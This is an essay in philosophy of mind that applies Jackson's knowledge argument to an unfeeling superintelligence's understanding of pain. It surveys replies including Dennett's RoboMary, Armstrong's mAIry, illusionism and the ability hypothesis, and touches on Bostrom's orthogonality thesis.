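# The knowledge argument applied to a superintelligence that has never suffered

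## The argument and the case it imagines

The knowledge argument opposes physicalism, the view that every fact is either physical or determined by physical facts. Its central claim is that someone could know all the physical facts about an experience and still not know what the experience is like. The philosopher Frank Jackson gave the argument its standard form in the 1980s, using a story about a scientist and colour vision. The version about artificial intelligence replaces colour with pain and the scientist with a machine called an unfeeling superintelligence. This machine has a mind far more capable than any human's and knows every physical and functional fact about pain, but it has never had an experience of any kind. (Functional facts are facts about what causes a state, what the state causes, and how it interacts with other states.) Philosophers disagree about whether such a mind would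 lack anything. Some who think it would lack something hold that it would not know that pain is bad.

In this debate, an "experience" is a conscious mental state. David Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, calls a mental state conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Seeing red and feeling a burn are such states, but the regulation of blood pressure presumably is not. Phenomenal consciousness is having states of this kind, and phenomenal knowledge is knowing what one of them is like for the one who has it.

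### Mary in the black-and-white room

Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, imagined Mary, a scientist who has to investigate the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision and acquires all the physical information about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. She knows which wavelengths stimulate the retina, and how this leads through the nervous system to the throat and lung movements that produce the sentence "The sky is blue". Then she leaves the room or gets a colour television. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something about the world and about other people's visual experience. Since she already had all the physical information, he concluded that there is more to know than that, and that physicalism is false.

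Four years later he set the argument out in steps. In slightly different words from those of Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, it runs:

1. Before her release, Mary knows every physical fact about other people.
2. Before her release, Mary does not know everything about other people, because on her release she learns something about them.
3. Therefore, some truths about other people lie outside the physical story.

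"Physical" facts here include those of completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and the causal and relational facts that follow from them, including functional roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* also counts the results of psychological experiments, as long as they can be stated without words for how experiences feel. One therefore cannot rebut the argument by saying that Mary has studied neurons but not how the mind works as a whole.

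Jackson did not claim to have proved his premises, only that they were highly plausible. He also tried to clarify what they do not depend on, and his clarifications matter more for a superintelligence than they did for Mary. He wrote that the argument does not depend on Mary having a weak imagination, because if physicalism were true, she would know what seeing red is like without needing to imagine it. Nor does it depend on her being a poor reasoner. When she leaves the room, she will not say that she could have worked it all out earlier with a few more inferences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* calls this the non-deducibility claim: no amount of reasoning from the complete physical truth would yield what Mary learns. If the claim is right, greater intelligence would not help a superintelligence in Mary's position, but if it is wrong,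 a superintelligence is the mind most likely to make the deduction that humans cannot.

Jackson also insisted that Mary's ignorance concerns other people. Before she has seen anything red there are no facts about her own experience of red for her to miss, and a physicalist can happily agree that her release creates some. The difficulty for physicalism is that other people's experiences had a feature all along of which she was unaware. (Jackson changed his mind in the late 1990s and now defends physicalism, though others have kept the argument alive.)

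### From colour to a burnt hand

Jackson used colour only as an example. His 1982 list of what physical information leaves out begins with "the hurtfulness of pains", and he said that the same style of argument would work for bodily sensations.

Suppose a cook puts a hand down on a hot stove. The unfeeling superintelligence can describe what happens in as much detail as anyone could want. Heat sets off nerve endings in the skin, signals travel to the spinal cord and on to the brain, and the hand jerks back before the cook has decided to move it. The superintelligence can predict that the cook will swear, run cold water over the hand and keep away from the stove for a while. It can also predict that the cook will rate the pain seven out of ten when a nurse asks, and it can trace that answer back to the brain state that produced it. It knows which drug, at what dose, would lower the rating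 to three.

The machine can know some things about the pain that seem to go beyond physiology. Jackson allowed that Mary could learn a little about colour experiences from black and white lectures, such as that the experience of yellow differs from that of blue nearly as much as the experience of white differs from that of black. Similarly, the machine can know that people find a bad burn worse than a pinprick, and that they use "searing" for burns but seldom for cramps. Such facts show how the cook's pain compares with other pains, but they do not seem to tell anyone what it is like for the cook. The machine seems unable to answer that question, though it can produce the answers that cooks give.

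Accurate predictions would not reveal the omission. Jackson defended the possibility that brain events cause both the hurtfulness of a pain and the behaviour that goes with it, so that the hurtfulness itself does not make people avoid pain or say "It hurts". If so, a machine that knew nothing of hurtfulness would still predict the cook perfectly. In 1958 Herbert Feigl described a similar observer, a Martian who can predict everything people do and say at a commemoration of the armistice but has no sentiments of compassion or piety (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Feigl thought the Martian would lack the imagery and empathy that depend on familiarity with such feelings.

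When Mary leaves her room, she seems to learn something, and this is the main evidence that she did not know it before. The machine's situation never changes, so its case lacks this evidence. The machine is more like the "mathematical archangel" that C. D. Broad imagined in 1925, which can perceive the exact structure of ammonia but cannot, Broad thought, predict its smell. A physicalist may simply deny that the archangel would be unable to predict the smell, which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, leaves the two sides with nothing more to say to each other. A physicalist who similarly denies that Mary lacked any knowledge in her room also has to explain why she seems to learn something when she leaves it.

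Engineers could give the machine an equivalent of Mary's release by altering it so that it can feel. Suppose they do, and it then has a pain just like the cook's. Would it learn something about what had happened to the cook? Jackson's 1982 paper has a similar story about Fred, who sees two colours where everyone else sees one. Jackson wrote that if surgeons could give other people Fred's visual system, those people would expect to know at last what he had been trying to tell them. It is hard not to expect the same of the altered machine. This expectation perhaps deserves less trust than the one about Mary, because she is human and other people can imagine her first sight of a tomato fairly well.

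### Two ways of never having suffered

A mind may never have suffered because it has never experienced anything, or because none of its experiences were unpleasant. The unfeeling superintelligence has no experience at all. Chalmers uses the term "philosophical Vulcan" for a conscious mind that sees, hears and thinks without ever feeling pleasure or displeasure, after the people in *Star Trek* who seem unemotional because they have learned to control their emotions. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels, and a philosophical Vulcan's experiences have none. Chalmers knows of no human being like this. He mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who does not feel physical pain and has little or no experience of fear, anxiety or sadness. She comes close to having no unpleasant experiences, but she has plenty of pleasant ones.

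The philosopher Thomas Metzinger's conditions for suffering help distinguish a Vulcan from the unfeeling superintelligence. According to the summary in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself that makes its states seem its own, has some states with negative valence, and cannot distance itself from those states by recognising them as representations. A Vulcan may fail only the valence condition, whereas the unfeeling superintelligence is not conscious, so the other conditions need not be considered.

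The superintelligence is not quite a philosophical zombie either. A zombie lacks consciousness but otherwise resembles a human being as closely as possible, so a zombie cook would snatch back a burnt hand and swear like anyone else. The superintelligence has only studied how pain works in others, and nothing in it has to work the same way.

The knowledge argument about pain requires only a mind that has never felt pain. Mary has had many experiences, though none of colour, and her closest counterpart would be a Vulcan with complete physical knowledge. But a Vulcan knows from its own case what it is to have an experience, and it might extrapolate from its neutral experiences to unpleasant ones, much as someone who has seen several shades of blue can work out how another would look. A mind with no experience has nothing to extrapolate from, so if it can find out what the burn is like, or that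 the burn is bad for the cook, it must do so from physical and functional knowledge alone. The stronger case, with no experience of any kind, is therefore the better test, because if a Vulcan succeeded, we could doubt where its knowledge came from.

A further question is whether a mind that has never suffered would care about suffering. Chalmers's Vulcans have goals, such as advancing science or helping those around them, and pursue them because they judge them important. Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, compares them with the philosopher David DeGrazia's angels, who are conscious, feel nothing, and do certain things simply because they are right. Kant seems to have doubted that such beings could act at all. In a lecture that Chalmers quotes, he said that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would know all objects "without being moved by them". Most of this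 literature is about whether a Vulcan's own life matters morally, not whether a Vulcan, or a machine with no experience, could know that the cook's pain does.

The superintelligence's lack of feeling is a stipulation, not a prediction. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) argues for withholding judgement about whether an advanced AI would be conscious, on the grounds that no existing theory explains why a physical or functional state should come with any experience, and that neither verdict is justified without such an explanation. Chalmers takes seriously the possibility that AI systems will become conscious before they can feel pleasure or pain, in which case a real superintelligence might be a Vulcan, a being that is conscious but feels neither.

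### The four steps from ignorance to indifference

Jackson's conclusion is about what kinds of facts there are. Reaching a conclusion about what a machine would value requires further steps, and the full argument has four.

1. GAP: the unfeeling superintelligence does not know what the cook's pain is like.
2. FACT: what it does not know is a fact, and not one that it already knows in some other way.
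3. BADNESS: that fact is the badness of the cook's pain, or reveals it.
4. CONCERN: whoever knew that fact would be moved to prevent such pain.

If all four are true, the machine lacks a piece of knowledge that would have moved it to prevent pain. It need not be indifferent to pain, though, because its builders may have given it the goal of preventing burns, as they might have given it any other. It would then pull the cook's hand away without knowing what a burn feels like.

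The main views differ in the first step they deny. Some philosophers deny GAP. They hold that a mind that really knew everything about the cook's nerves, brain and behaviour would know what the burn was like. Others accept that the machine lacks something but deny FACT. Depending on the account, it lacks the ability to recognise, remember and imagine pain, a direct awareness of pain that philosophers call acquaintance, or a way of thinking about pain that people normally get by having it. Such views are possible because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person can come to know an old fact in a new way, so incomplete knowledge of a subject does not by itself show that the knower has missed a fact.

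Someone can accept FACT without accepting BADNESS. In 1982 Jackson thought that physical information leaves out how pain feels, but nothing in his argument makes this a fact about value. A philosopher who doubts that there are any objective facts about value will also stop at FACT. So will a philosopher who believes in such facts but thinks the machine could learn that burns are bad by reasoning, or by taking the cook's word for it. The machine would then know that the burn is bad without knowing how it feels. Accepting BADNESS means holding that a mind without feeling misses a fact about value, as Guy Kahane does in his normative version of the knowledge argument. Someone who accepts BADNESS can still deny CONCERN, since a person might know that something is bad and not be moved by it.

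The case matters outside the philosophy of mind because of a dispute about how superintelligent machines would behave. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, even counting grains of sand. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Some moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts, reply that a superintelligence would discover those facts and act on them. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, sets out a version due to Häggström, on which moral truths exist, a superintelligence could know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) calls the general form of this reply the motivating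 belief objection. An obvious truth for such a machine to discover would be that suffering is bad, but a superintelligence that has never felt anything might be unable to discover it. Bostrom allowed for this possibility when he wrote that, even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully comprehends them, an intelligent agent might lack a faculty that full comprehension requires. If the four steps are sound, the capacity to feel is such a faculty. A realist could then be right that pain is objectively bad and that knowing this motivates the knower, but wrong to expect a machine that has never felt anything to know it.

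## The view that complete knowledge of how pain works leaves nothing out

Anyone who denies GAP is saying that the unfeeling superintelligence already knows what the cook's burn is like. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the equivalent claim about Mary for decades, holding that she gains nothing when she leaves her room. Few others defended it. Most physicalists concede that she gains something, but disagree about what it is.

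### Failing to imagine complete knowledge

According to Dennett, people who hear the story imagine someone who knows a great deal about colour, although it asks them to imagine someone who knows everything about it. They correctly see that the person they imagine would learn something from seeing a tomato for the first time, then apply that conclusion to the person in the story. In a 1991 passage quoted by MIT's *24.09 Minds and Machines*, he conceded that Mary would learn something in any "realistic, readily imaginable version of the story", but he thought this was a fact about what people can readily imagine.

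Dennett (2005), in *Sweet Dreams*, returns to his alternative ending to the story. Mary's captors try to trick her with a bright blue banana, but she says at once that bananas are yellow and this one is blue. She had worked out beforehand what impression a blue object would make on her nervous system and what thoughts it would set off, so the colour does not surprise her. Dennett thought that his ending and Jackson's had equal standing until somebody produced an argument for one of them.

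The banana story can be adapted to pain. Engineers give the superintelligence the capacity to feel, tell it that its first sensation will be a burn, and give it a cramp instead. If Dennett is right, it will complain that this is a cramp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply to the original story that also applies here. Perhaps Mary forms a new way of thinking about blue when she sees the banana, and connects it with what she has read. Her quick recognition would then not show that she already knew what blue was like. Dennett's argument requires that she did, but he simply asserts it, joking that she deduced the look of red in a proof of 4,765 steps and then needed only a 300-step lemma for green.

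The philosopher William Lycan, in correspondence with Dennett, gave a reason to think there could be no such proof. He said that someone who knows what seeing blue is like can hardly put it into words and ends up saying "It's like ... this", and that nobody can deduce from impersonal science what "this" stands for. Dennett answered that the description might just need a great many words. A short description can tell someone who has never seen or touched a triangle what to expect, and a good novelist can convey Paris by moonlight in a few thousand words. Red might need ten billion words, and a reader with the patience and memory to take them in. Jackson's argument requires the deduction to be strictly impossible, and Dennett saw no argument that it is.

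This defence suits a superintelligence better than it suits Mary, because it is easy to imagine a superintelligence reading ten billion words. Two arguments in the Stanford Encyclopedia also favour Dennett. Daniel Stoljar points out that people today do not know all the physical facts that Mary knows, and one of the unknown facts may be what makes the deduction possible. Tom McClelland adds that anyone who wants to rule this out must give reasons to think that even a completed science would not entail the facts about experience. Those reasons would refute physicalism by themselves, which would make Mary's story redundant. But Dennett's choice of triangles as an example favours his view. A description can convey a triangle because a triangle consists of parts in certain relations, and the dispute is about whether the hurtfulness of a burn is like that.

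Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner (2022) asked non-philosophers whether Mary, while still in the room, would know what it is like to see red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 82% agreed with Jackson that she would not, and that this held across a range of demographic groups. These respondents may have thought that Mary is missing a truth, or only that she cannot picture red. They were also judging a human scientist's knowledge of colour, so the figure may not apply to a machine's knowledge of what a burn feels like. Dennett had already granted that most people's unexamined assumptions imply dualism, the view that the mind is something more than physical. He compared trusting those assumptions with rejecting Copernicus because the Earth does not seem to move. If he is right that people cannot imagine complete knowledge, the survey result does not answer his objection.

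### RoboMary

Dennett also tried to show how Mary might do it by imagining her as a robot. RoboMary is a Mark 19, a model that normally has colour vision. Her cameras are black-and-white, but everything behind them is normal. While she waits for colour cameras, she learns all there is to know about how Mark 19s see colour, including the code in which they represent a million shades. She can even place coloured objects in front of herself and other Mark 19s and compare what happens inside each robot.

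She then writes software that looks up the usual colour of whatever is in front of her and inserts the right code numbers into her picture, so that a ripe banana gets the code for yellow. She compares her registers, the memory cells that briefly hold these numbers, with those of other Mark 19s looking at the same objects, and corrects her software until they match. When the colour cameras arrive, she switches the software off, opens her eyes and notices no difference, so she has to check that the new cameras are there.

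Dennett adds a software lock to answer the objection that RoboMary has simply given herself colour experiences early, as Mary might by rubbing her closed eyes until she saw coloured spots. RoboMary can't break the lock, which restricts her colour registers to shades of grey whether she is seeing or imagining. She builds a model of herself, without the lock, in spare memory. When she looks at a ripe tomato, her own system registers grey and goes through thousands of further reactions, a total response that Dennett calls state A. The model goes into state B, the total response she would have had if she had seen the tomato as red. RoboMary notes every difference between A and B and adjusts herself into state B. Dennett claims that she now knows what it is like to see a red tomato, and that nothing will surprise her when the lock comes off.

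State B is the condition in which an experience of red would have left her, not the experience itself. Dennett illustrates it with Swamp Mary. A bolt of lightning happens to rearrange her brain into the state that seeing a red rose would have produced. She has never seen red, yet she reacts to her first red rose as if it were her second. People can forget their first experience of a colour and still know what the colour is like, so it is hard to insist that Swamp Mary does not know what red is like.

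If this works for pain, the superintelligence could know what a burn is like without having had one. It would model a version of itself that can feel, work out what state a burn would leave that version in, and copy that state. But RoboMary has the advantage of being built like any other Mark 19 apart from her cameras, so there is a definite answer to what seeing red would do to her. The superintelligence has no equipment for feeling, so it would first have to choose a design for some. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly says that a being whose visual system was unsuited to any visual experience arguably could not learn to imagine colours from physical knowledge, even if Mary could.

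Some people object that RoboMary's story is irrelevant because robots have no experiences. Dennett replied that this objection assumes that materialism is false, since on his version of materialism people are robots too, "made of robots made of robots".

### What mAIry gains on leaving the room

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, used an artificial agent to suggest why Mary would be startled by her first sight of a colour even if she could predict everything about it. *mAIry's room* (Armstrong, 2019) begins with two agents that learn from rewards, each of which can see the other's reward as well as its own. Each agent treats the other's reward as information that is useful only if it helps to predict or increase its own, and would give up all knowledge of it for the smallest gain in its own reward. Nor would it exchange its own reward for perfect information about that reward.

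Armstrong then considers agents that estimate how good each situation is and revise the estimates when a reward differs from what they predicted. When such an agent receives an unexpectedly low reward, it revises its estimates of all the situations that led up to it, but when the other agent receives one, the first agent only finds itself in an unusual situation. Armstrong compares receiving an extreme reward to feeling extreme pleasure or pain, which also changes a person immediately and involuntarily. He thinks it would go too far to call these reward signals qualia, the felt qualities of experiences.

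mAIry is a version of Mary that stores its knowledge in the connection weights of a neural network and has never encountered purple. It knows all about light, cameras and neural networks, including its own. For simplicity, Armstrong supposes that the network has "seen purple" when the activation of one particular node passes a threshold. mAIry can identify this node, say exactly which stimuli would activate it, and predict how the weights would change afterwards.

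mAIry's response to leaving the room depends on whether it can modify itself. If it can, it may already have activated the node and undergone the changes, in which case a purple flower gives it no new information and produces nothing like a "wow". If it cannot, the flower strongly activates the node for the first time and sets off a series of changes in the network, which is mAIry's "wow" moment. mAIry had predicted the whole event, but it could not make it happen earlier or prevent it after seeing purple.

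If that is right, Mary could be surprised without having missed any fact, so her surprise is weaker evidence for GAP than it seemed. A critic can accept every detail about the weights and still ask whether mAIry felt anything. Armstrong concluded that qualia are real and distinct from pure information, but entirely physical. In 1982, Jackson could have accepted all of this except the claim that qualia are physical.

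### Why Jackson changed his mind

Jackson explained his change of mind in an interview, Marshall's *Mary's Room and Stuff*. Australian materialists had convinced him that a dualist must be an epiphenomenalist, someone who thinks that the felt qualities of experiences have no physical effects. In 1982 he argued that this view was acceptable, but he later became deeply sceptical of it. His main worry was that, if epiphenomenalism is true, people's behaviour carries no information about how they feel. The cook's words "It hurts" would have purely physical causes, and a nurse who heard them would learn nothing about how the burn felt.

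Robinson (2016), in *Why Frank should not have jilted Mary*, explains Jackson's change of mind differently, writing that Jackson no longer thinks epiphenomenalism is coherent. Jackson's own statement is milder. He still allows that there may be properties people can know nothing about because the properties don't affect them, but he finds it hard to believe that felt qualities are among them. Robinson also argues against the change of mind. He says the knowledge argument leads to epiphenomenalism only if one adds that the physical world is causally closed, meaning that nothing non-physical affects it, and he thinks we need not accept that.

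A reason to think that an argument fails does not show where it fails. Jackson, in *Mind and Illusion*, tries to find the mistake. Many physicalists say that the physical facts determine what seeing red is like, but that nobody could deduce the one from the other. Jackson rejects this. He compares the discovery that the temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules, which he sets out as a short argument:

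1. Temperature in gases is whatever does such and such. (This is part of the concept of temperature.)
2. What does such and such is mean molecular kinetic energy. (This is a discovery.)
3. Therefore, temperature in gases is mean molecular kinetic energy.

Without the first premise, Jackson says, the discovery would give people no more reason to identify temperature with molecular energy than to conclude that gases have no temperature. He thinks this holds generally, so that a physicalist has no reason to believe anything about the world that does not follow a priori, by reasoning alone, from the physical account of it. A physicalist must therefore show how the nature of colour experience could follow in this way. People need not be able to do the reasoning themselves. The location of the universe's centre of gravity follows from the masses and positions of its parts, but the calculation is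 far beyond human powers. If the same holds for pain, a mind with enough information and computing power could deduce what the burn is like, as deniers of GAP believe.

Jackson's positive proposal is representationalism, the view that what an experience is like is a matter of how it represents things as being. When someone sees a tomato, the experience represents the tomato as red, but nothing in the mind is red. People mistake the redness that the experience attributes to the tomato for a property of the experience itself, and then wonder why no physical account of the brain includes it. Jackson says in *Postscript on Qualia* that Mary's new information seems to be about more than the physical, which gives people the "strong but mistaken intuition" that she learns something new about how things are. He says in the interview that both sides accept that she has new kinds of experience after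 her release, but disagree about the nature of those experiences.

Pain fits this proposal less well than colour does. The pain of a burn may represent damage to the hand, but something can represent damage without hurting. Jackson mentions that some philosophers have reservations about bodily sensations, because people's attitudes to them arguably contribute to how they feel. He says that how much we dislike a pain is arguably part of its feel. If the dislike is only a strong tendency to want the sensation to stop, the superintelligence knows all about it. But if the dislike has a feel of its own, it is still an open question whether the superintelligence knows what that feel is like.

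### Illusionism and the badness of pain

Dennett's position is more radical than Jackson's. People can recognise, compare and remember their experiences, and in his view these capacities lead them to believe that experiences also have an "intrinsic phenomenal character". He thinks this phenomenal character is an illusion, a view called illusionism. An illusionist can accept that the cook is in pain, if that means being in a state that grips the cook's attention and that the cook would do almost anything to end, but denies that the pain also has a phenomenal side. On this view, the superintelligence misses no phenomenal facts because there are none, and it can also explain why the cook is so sure that there are.

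If a burn is bad because of its phenomenal feel, and illusionists are right that it has no such feel, then it is not bad. Illusionists can avoid this conclusion by denying that badness depends on phenomenal feel. François Kammerer argued in 2022 that phenomenal consciousness is probably normatively insignificant, meaning that it makes little or no difference to what is good or bad or to whose interests count. He defends this argument in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024) against Leonard Dung, who thinks that value and moral status depend on sentience.

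On Kammerer's view, the cook's burn can still be bad for some other reason, for instance because the cook desperately wants it to stop. The superintelligence knows that the cook wants this, so it would know everything that makes the burn bad, and BADNESS would be false along with GAP. This is hard to accept, however, because most people would probably begin with how it feels if asked why it is bad to burn a hand.

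### Whether a mind could know all about pain and feel none

Everything so far depends on the superintelligence being able to know all about pain without having any. Functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever state has the right causes and effects, gives some reason to doubt this. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) defines computational functionalism as the view that any system that runs the right computation thereby has the mental state, whatever the system is made of. The superintelligence could learn about the cook's burn by simulating the cook's whole nervous system, but if computational functionalism is true, the simulation would be in pain.

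The same difficulty affects Locked RoboMary. Her unlocked model goes into the state of a normal Mark 19 that is seeing red, so on a functionalist view the model presumably sees red. She would then be learning from an experience that occurs in her own memory, even if she is not the one having it. Similarly, a cook simulated inside the superintelligence might suffer even if the superintelligence never did.

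The superintelligence must know how pain functions without carrying out the function if it is to be safely free of pain. This is possible in ordinary cases, as when a cardiologist understands how a heart works without pumping blood. *The Pretty Hard Problem and Robot Consciousness* describes human "sensory mimics", who have only symbolic information where other people have sight or hearing, yet behave as though they had those senses. The superintelligence could hold its knowledge of the burn in a similar form, as a huge body of statements from which it derives the cook's behaviour. It is less clear whether it could predict every groan without, in effect, going through the cook's brain processes one at a time. A functionalist would have to say how much of this it could do before pain occurred.

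In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026), the neuropsychologist Mark Solms, Grimbly and colleagues argue that some functions cannot occur without feeling. They describe an organism with several needs that it must keep within limits. A lack of oxygen is bad for the organism, though not for the universe, and in that limited sense its badness is subjective. The needs also differ in kind, so the organism cannot add them into one total. An animal in a burning building that combined overheating and suffocation into a single score might avoid the flames and suffocate. The organism also cannot attend to every need at once, so it must prioritise some. They argue that a feeling simply is a prioritised state of this sort. If Mary studied feelings instead of vision, they write, she would know that there must be something it is like to be such a system.

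If they are right, the superintelligence can be unfeeling only if it does not regulate its own needs in this way, and it can work out that the cook feels something. This does not refute GAP, because one can know that being burnt feels like something without knowing what it feels like. They also argue that swapping two people's experiences of red and green would have no effects, whereas swapping pleasure and pain would lead to fatal choices. They concede that this shows only that if an affect is conscious, there are limits on what it could feel like.

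Bishop and Nasuto take the opposite view of simulation. They defend the computer scientist Alexander Lerchner's charge that computational functionalism commits an "abstraction fallacy" by treating an abstract description of a physical process as if it were the process. John Searle made a similar point when he remarked that nobody gets wet from a simulated storm. Bishop and Nasuto think consciousness depends on the physical organisation of living, metabolising systems, though they leave open whether people could build an artificial system with the right dynamics. If they are right, the superintelligence can simulate every neuron in the cook's brain without producing any pain. The imagined case is then coherent, but GAP remains undecided, because the superintelligence might still learn everything about pain from a simulation that feels none, just as a meteorologist can learn from a weather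 model how much rain will fall.

The philosopher Ron Chrisley makes a different objection, that physical omniscience without the experience is logically inconsistent. His argument relies on "epistemic blindspots", truths that a particular person cannot know. One example is the sentence "Mary does not know that this sentence is true". If she knew that it was true, it would be false, and nobody can know something false. So she does not know it, and it is true. If physicalism is correct, facts about what Mary knows are physical facts, so this is a physical fact that she does not know.

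Giving Mary a more limited omniscience avoids the contradiction, but Chrisley argues that it makes the knowledge argument invalid. There are some physical facts that she can know only after she sees red. An example would be the sentence "Either Mary has seen red, or she does not know that this sentence is true". She cannot know this while she is in the room, for the same reason as before, but once she has seen red, the first half is true and she can know the whole sentence is true. So she could learn a new truth on her release without learning anything non-physical. One could write a similar sentence about the superintelligence and its first pain.

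This is a real problem for any version of the argument that requires the superintelligence to know every physical fact. It seems less serious for the story about the cook. The superintelligence appears to lack a truth about the cook's burn, so a defender of the argument can require it to know only the physical facts about that burn. Those facts do not include riddles about the superintelligence's own knowledge.

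### Deducing a description of pain and knowing how it feels

The best reply to Dennett is in Alter's *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience*. Alter agrees with Dennett that someone could know what seeing red is like without having seen it, and thinks it reasonable to say that Swamp Mary does. But the knowledge argument claims only that nobody could deduce what seeing red is like from the physical facts, and Alter points out that RoboMary does not deduce it. She uses her physical knowledge to put herself into a state, and she learns what seeing red is like by being in that state.

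He explains the difference using the fact that a trapezoid's angles add up to 360 degrees. One can prove this from Euclid's axioms. One could also come to know it by using a future neuroscientist's device that puts people into the brain state of someone who knows the sum, but only if they first think about the axioms for a few seconds. People who use the device make essential use of the axioms, but they don't deduce the sum from them. RoboMary's method is like using the device, and so is mAIry's when it activates its own node.

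When Alter and Sven Walter put this objection to Dennett, he replied that it relied on an "improbable and extravagant distinction" between deduction and other ways of using knowledge to enlighten oneself. Alter answered that the premise Dennett was attacking is specifically about deduction. He also thinks that changing the story will not help. If the state RoboMary puts herself into contains information about what red is like, she got that information by some means other than deduction. Otherwise, it is hard to see how the state could help her work it out. Beaton (2005), in *What RoboDennett still doesn't know*, also finds a flaw in Dennett's reasoning, but locates it in functionalism itself and thinks it depends on Dennett's view that no fact settles what having an experience amounts to.

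Alter's objection shows that Dennett has not produced the deduction, but it leaves open whether a superintelligence could. There is reason to doubt that it could, because the deduction would have to yield knowledge of how a burn feels. We can deduce that a substance is liquid from facts about its molecules because being liquid is a matter of how the substance behaves. The superintelligence can likewise deduce a full description of the cook's burn from facts about the cook, including the words the cook will choose for it. Someone who has been burnt can recognise the feeling from this description, but the superintelligence can understand every word of it through causes and effects alone, apparently without knowing how the burn feels.

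David Chalmers's explanation, quoted in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience* (Shabasson, 2024), is that there is "something intrinsically epistemic about experience", so that merely having an experience puts a person in an intimate epistemic relation to it. Reading a description does not put anyone in that relation. Dennett would say that the burnt reader differs from the superintelligence in having further capacities, which the superintelligence could describe completely and perhaps install in itself.

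The disagreement is about whether pain has a counterpart of the first premise in Jackson's argument about temperature. The counterpart would be that "pain" just means whatever state has certain causes and effects. If that is true, the superintelligence can complete the deduction. If people also use the word for something they know from having been hurt, the deduction lacks a premise, and greater intelligence would not supply it.

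## The view that it lacks an ability, an acquaintance or a concept, but no fact

Most physicalists accept GAP but deny FACT, so they have to say what the unfeeling superintelligence lacks if not a fact. Their three main answers are the ability hypothesis, the acquaintance hypothesis and the appeal to phenomenal concepts, which are ways of thinking about an experience that one normally gains by having the experience.

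### Knowing how instead of knowing that

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis developed the ability hypothesis. Nemirow equated knowing what an experience is like with knowing how to imagine having it. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, listed the abilities to recognise the experience, to imagine it, and to predict one's own behaviour by imaginative experiments. In his example, people who have tasted Vegemite, a yeast-based spread, can easily predict whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lessons in physics and physiology cannot give anyone this ability, but Lewis thought nobody would have expected them to. *What Experience Teaches* (Lewis, 1988) lists the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience.

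The cook has gained abilities like these. If someone offers the cook fifty pounds to hold the same hand on the stove for three seconds, the cook can imagine doing it and will refuse. The cook will also recognise the feeling if it comes back.

Lewis denied that experience gives people phenomenal information, where "information" means something that rules out possibilities. If tasting Vegemite gave people such information, there would have to be two possibilities that were alike in every physical respect and differed only in how Vegemite tastes, which a physicalist cannot allow. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, points out that almost everyone overlooks this special sense of "information" and takes the hypothesis to exclude knowledge of truths altogether. Lewis's main argument was that phenomenal information is the only alternative to his view, that physicalism rules it out,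 and that abilities explain everything it was supposed to explain. Because this argument assumes physicalism, it gives physicalists a reason to accept the hypothesis but offers very little to someone still wondering whether physicalism is true.

Lewis also described a machine in nearly the same position as the superintelligence. Its data bank stores what people tell it and reasons about it, and a second device makes a template of any pattern it meets and uses the template to recognize the pattern later. Such a machine need not be able to make templates from descriptions alone. If it has a full description of a pattern but no template, Lewis wrote, "it lacks an ability but it doesn't lack information", though he added that it lacks the information in usable form. When someone shows it the pattern, it makes a template and gains an ability but no information. Lewis thought people might be rather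 like this machine.

### What is left for the machine to be unable to do

The superintelligence already has some of the abilities on Lewis's list, or similar ones, which complicates the comparison. It can recognise a burn from a scan of the cook's brain more reliably than any nurse, and perhaps more reliably than the cook could when confused or half-conscious. It can also predict better than the cook whether the cook will take the fifty pounds.

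These are not quite the abilities Lewis had in mind, because the cook recognises the pain by feeling it and predicts by imagining it, whereas the machine measures and calculates. But anyone who relies on this difference has changed the ability hypothesis, as Howell (2007) argued about Mary in *The Knowledge Argument and Objectivity*. Mary knows what a brain looks like when its owner sees red, so she could recognise her own brain in that state. She could also imagine it in that state, just as a stiff person can imagine touching their toes. The ability she gains on her release is to recognise the experience by introspection, and the hypothesis is incomplete until someone explains what is special about that method.

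Engineers might even give the superintelligence the ability to recognise pain without inference. Paul Raymont argued that a person could recognise a type of visual experience in this way without ever having had it, and so without knowing what it is like. *The Ability Hypothesis* (2016) defends Nemirow and Lewis against him. The ability is easy to imagine in a machine, at least, because engineers could install a detector that stayed idle until the machine first felt a burn and then identified the pain at once.

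Remembering adds little to the list. In *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten*, Coleman describes Jill, who has tasted wasabi. If she calls up the flavour but has forgotten when she tasted it, she is doing just what she would do if she imagined it. That leaves the ability to imagine an experience, which the philosopher D. H. Mellor held to be both necessary and sufficient for knowing what the experience is like.

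Kind, in *Mary's Powers of Imagination*, objects that Mary could already imagine seeing red in her room, even if she got it wrong, just as an expectant mother who imagines her baby with too little hair is still imagining that baby. A defender of the ability hypothesis might reply that Mary gains the ability to imagine red correctly. Mellor had already said that imagining an experience correctly means imagining it in a way that makes one recognise it when one has it. Paul Noordhof preferred "identify", because "recognise" suggests that one has had the experience before. Kind thinks that adding correctness does not save the hypothesis.

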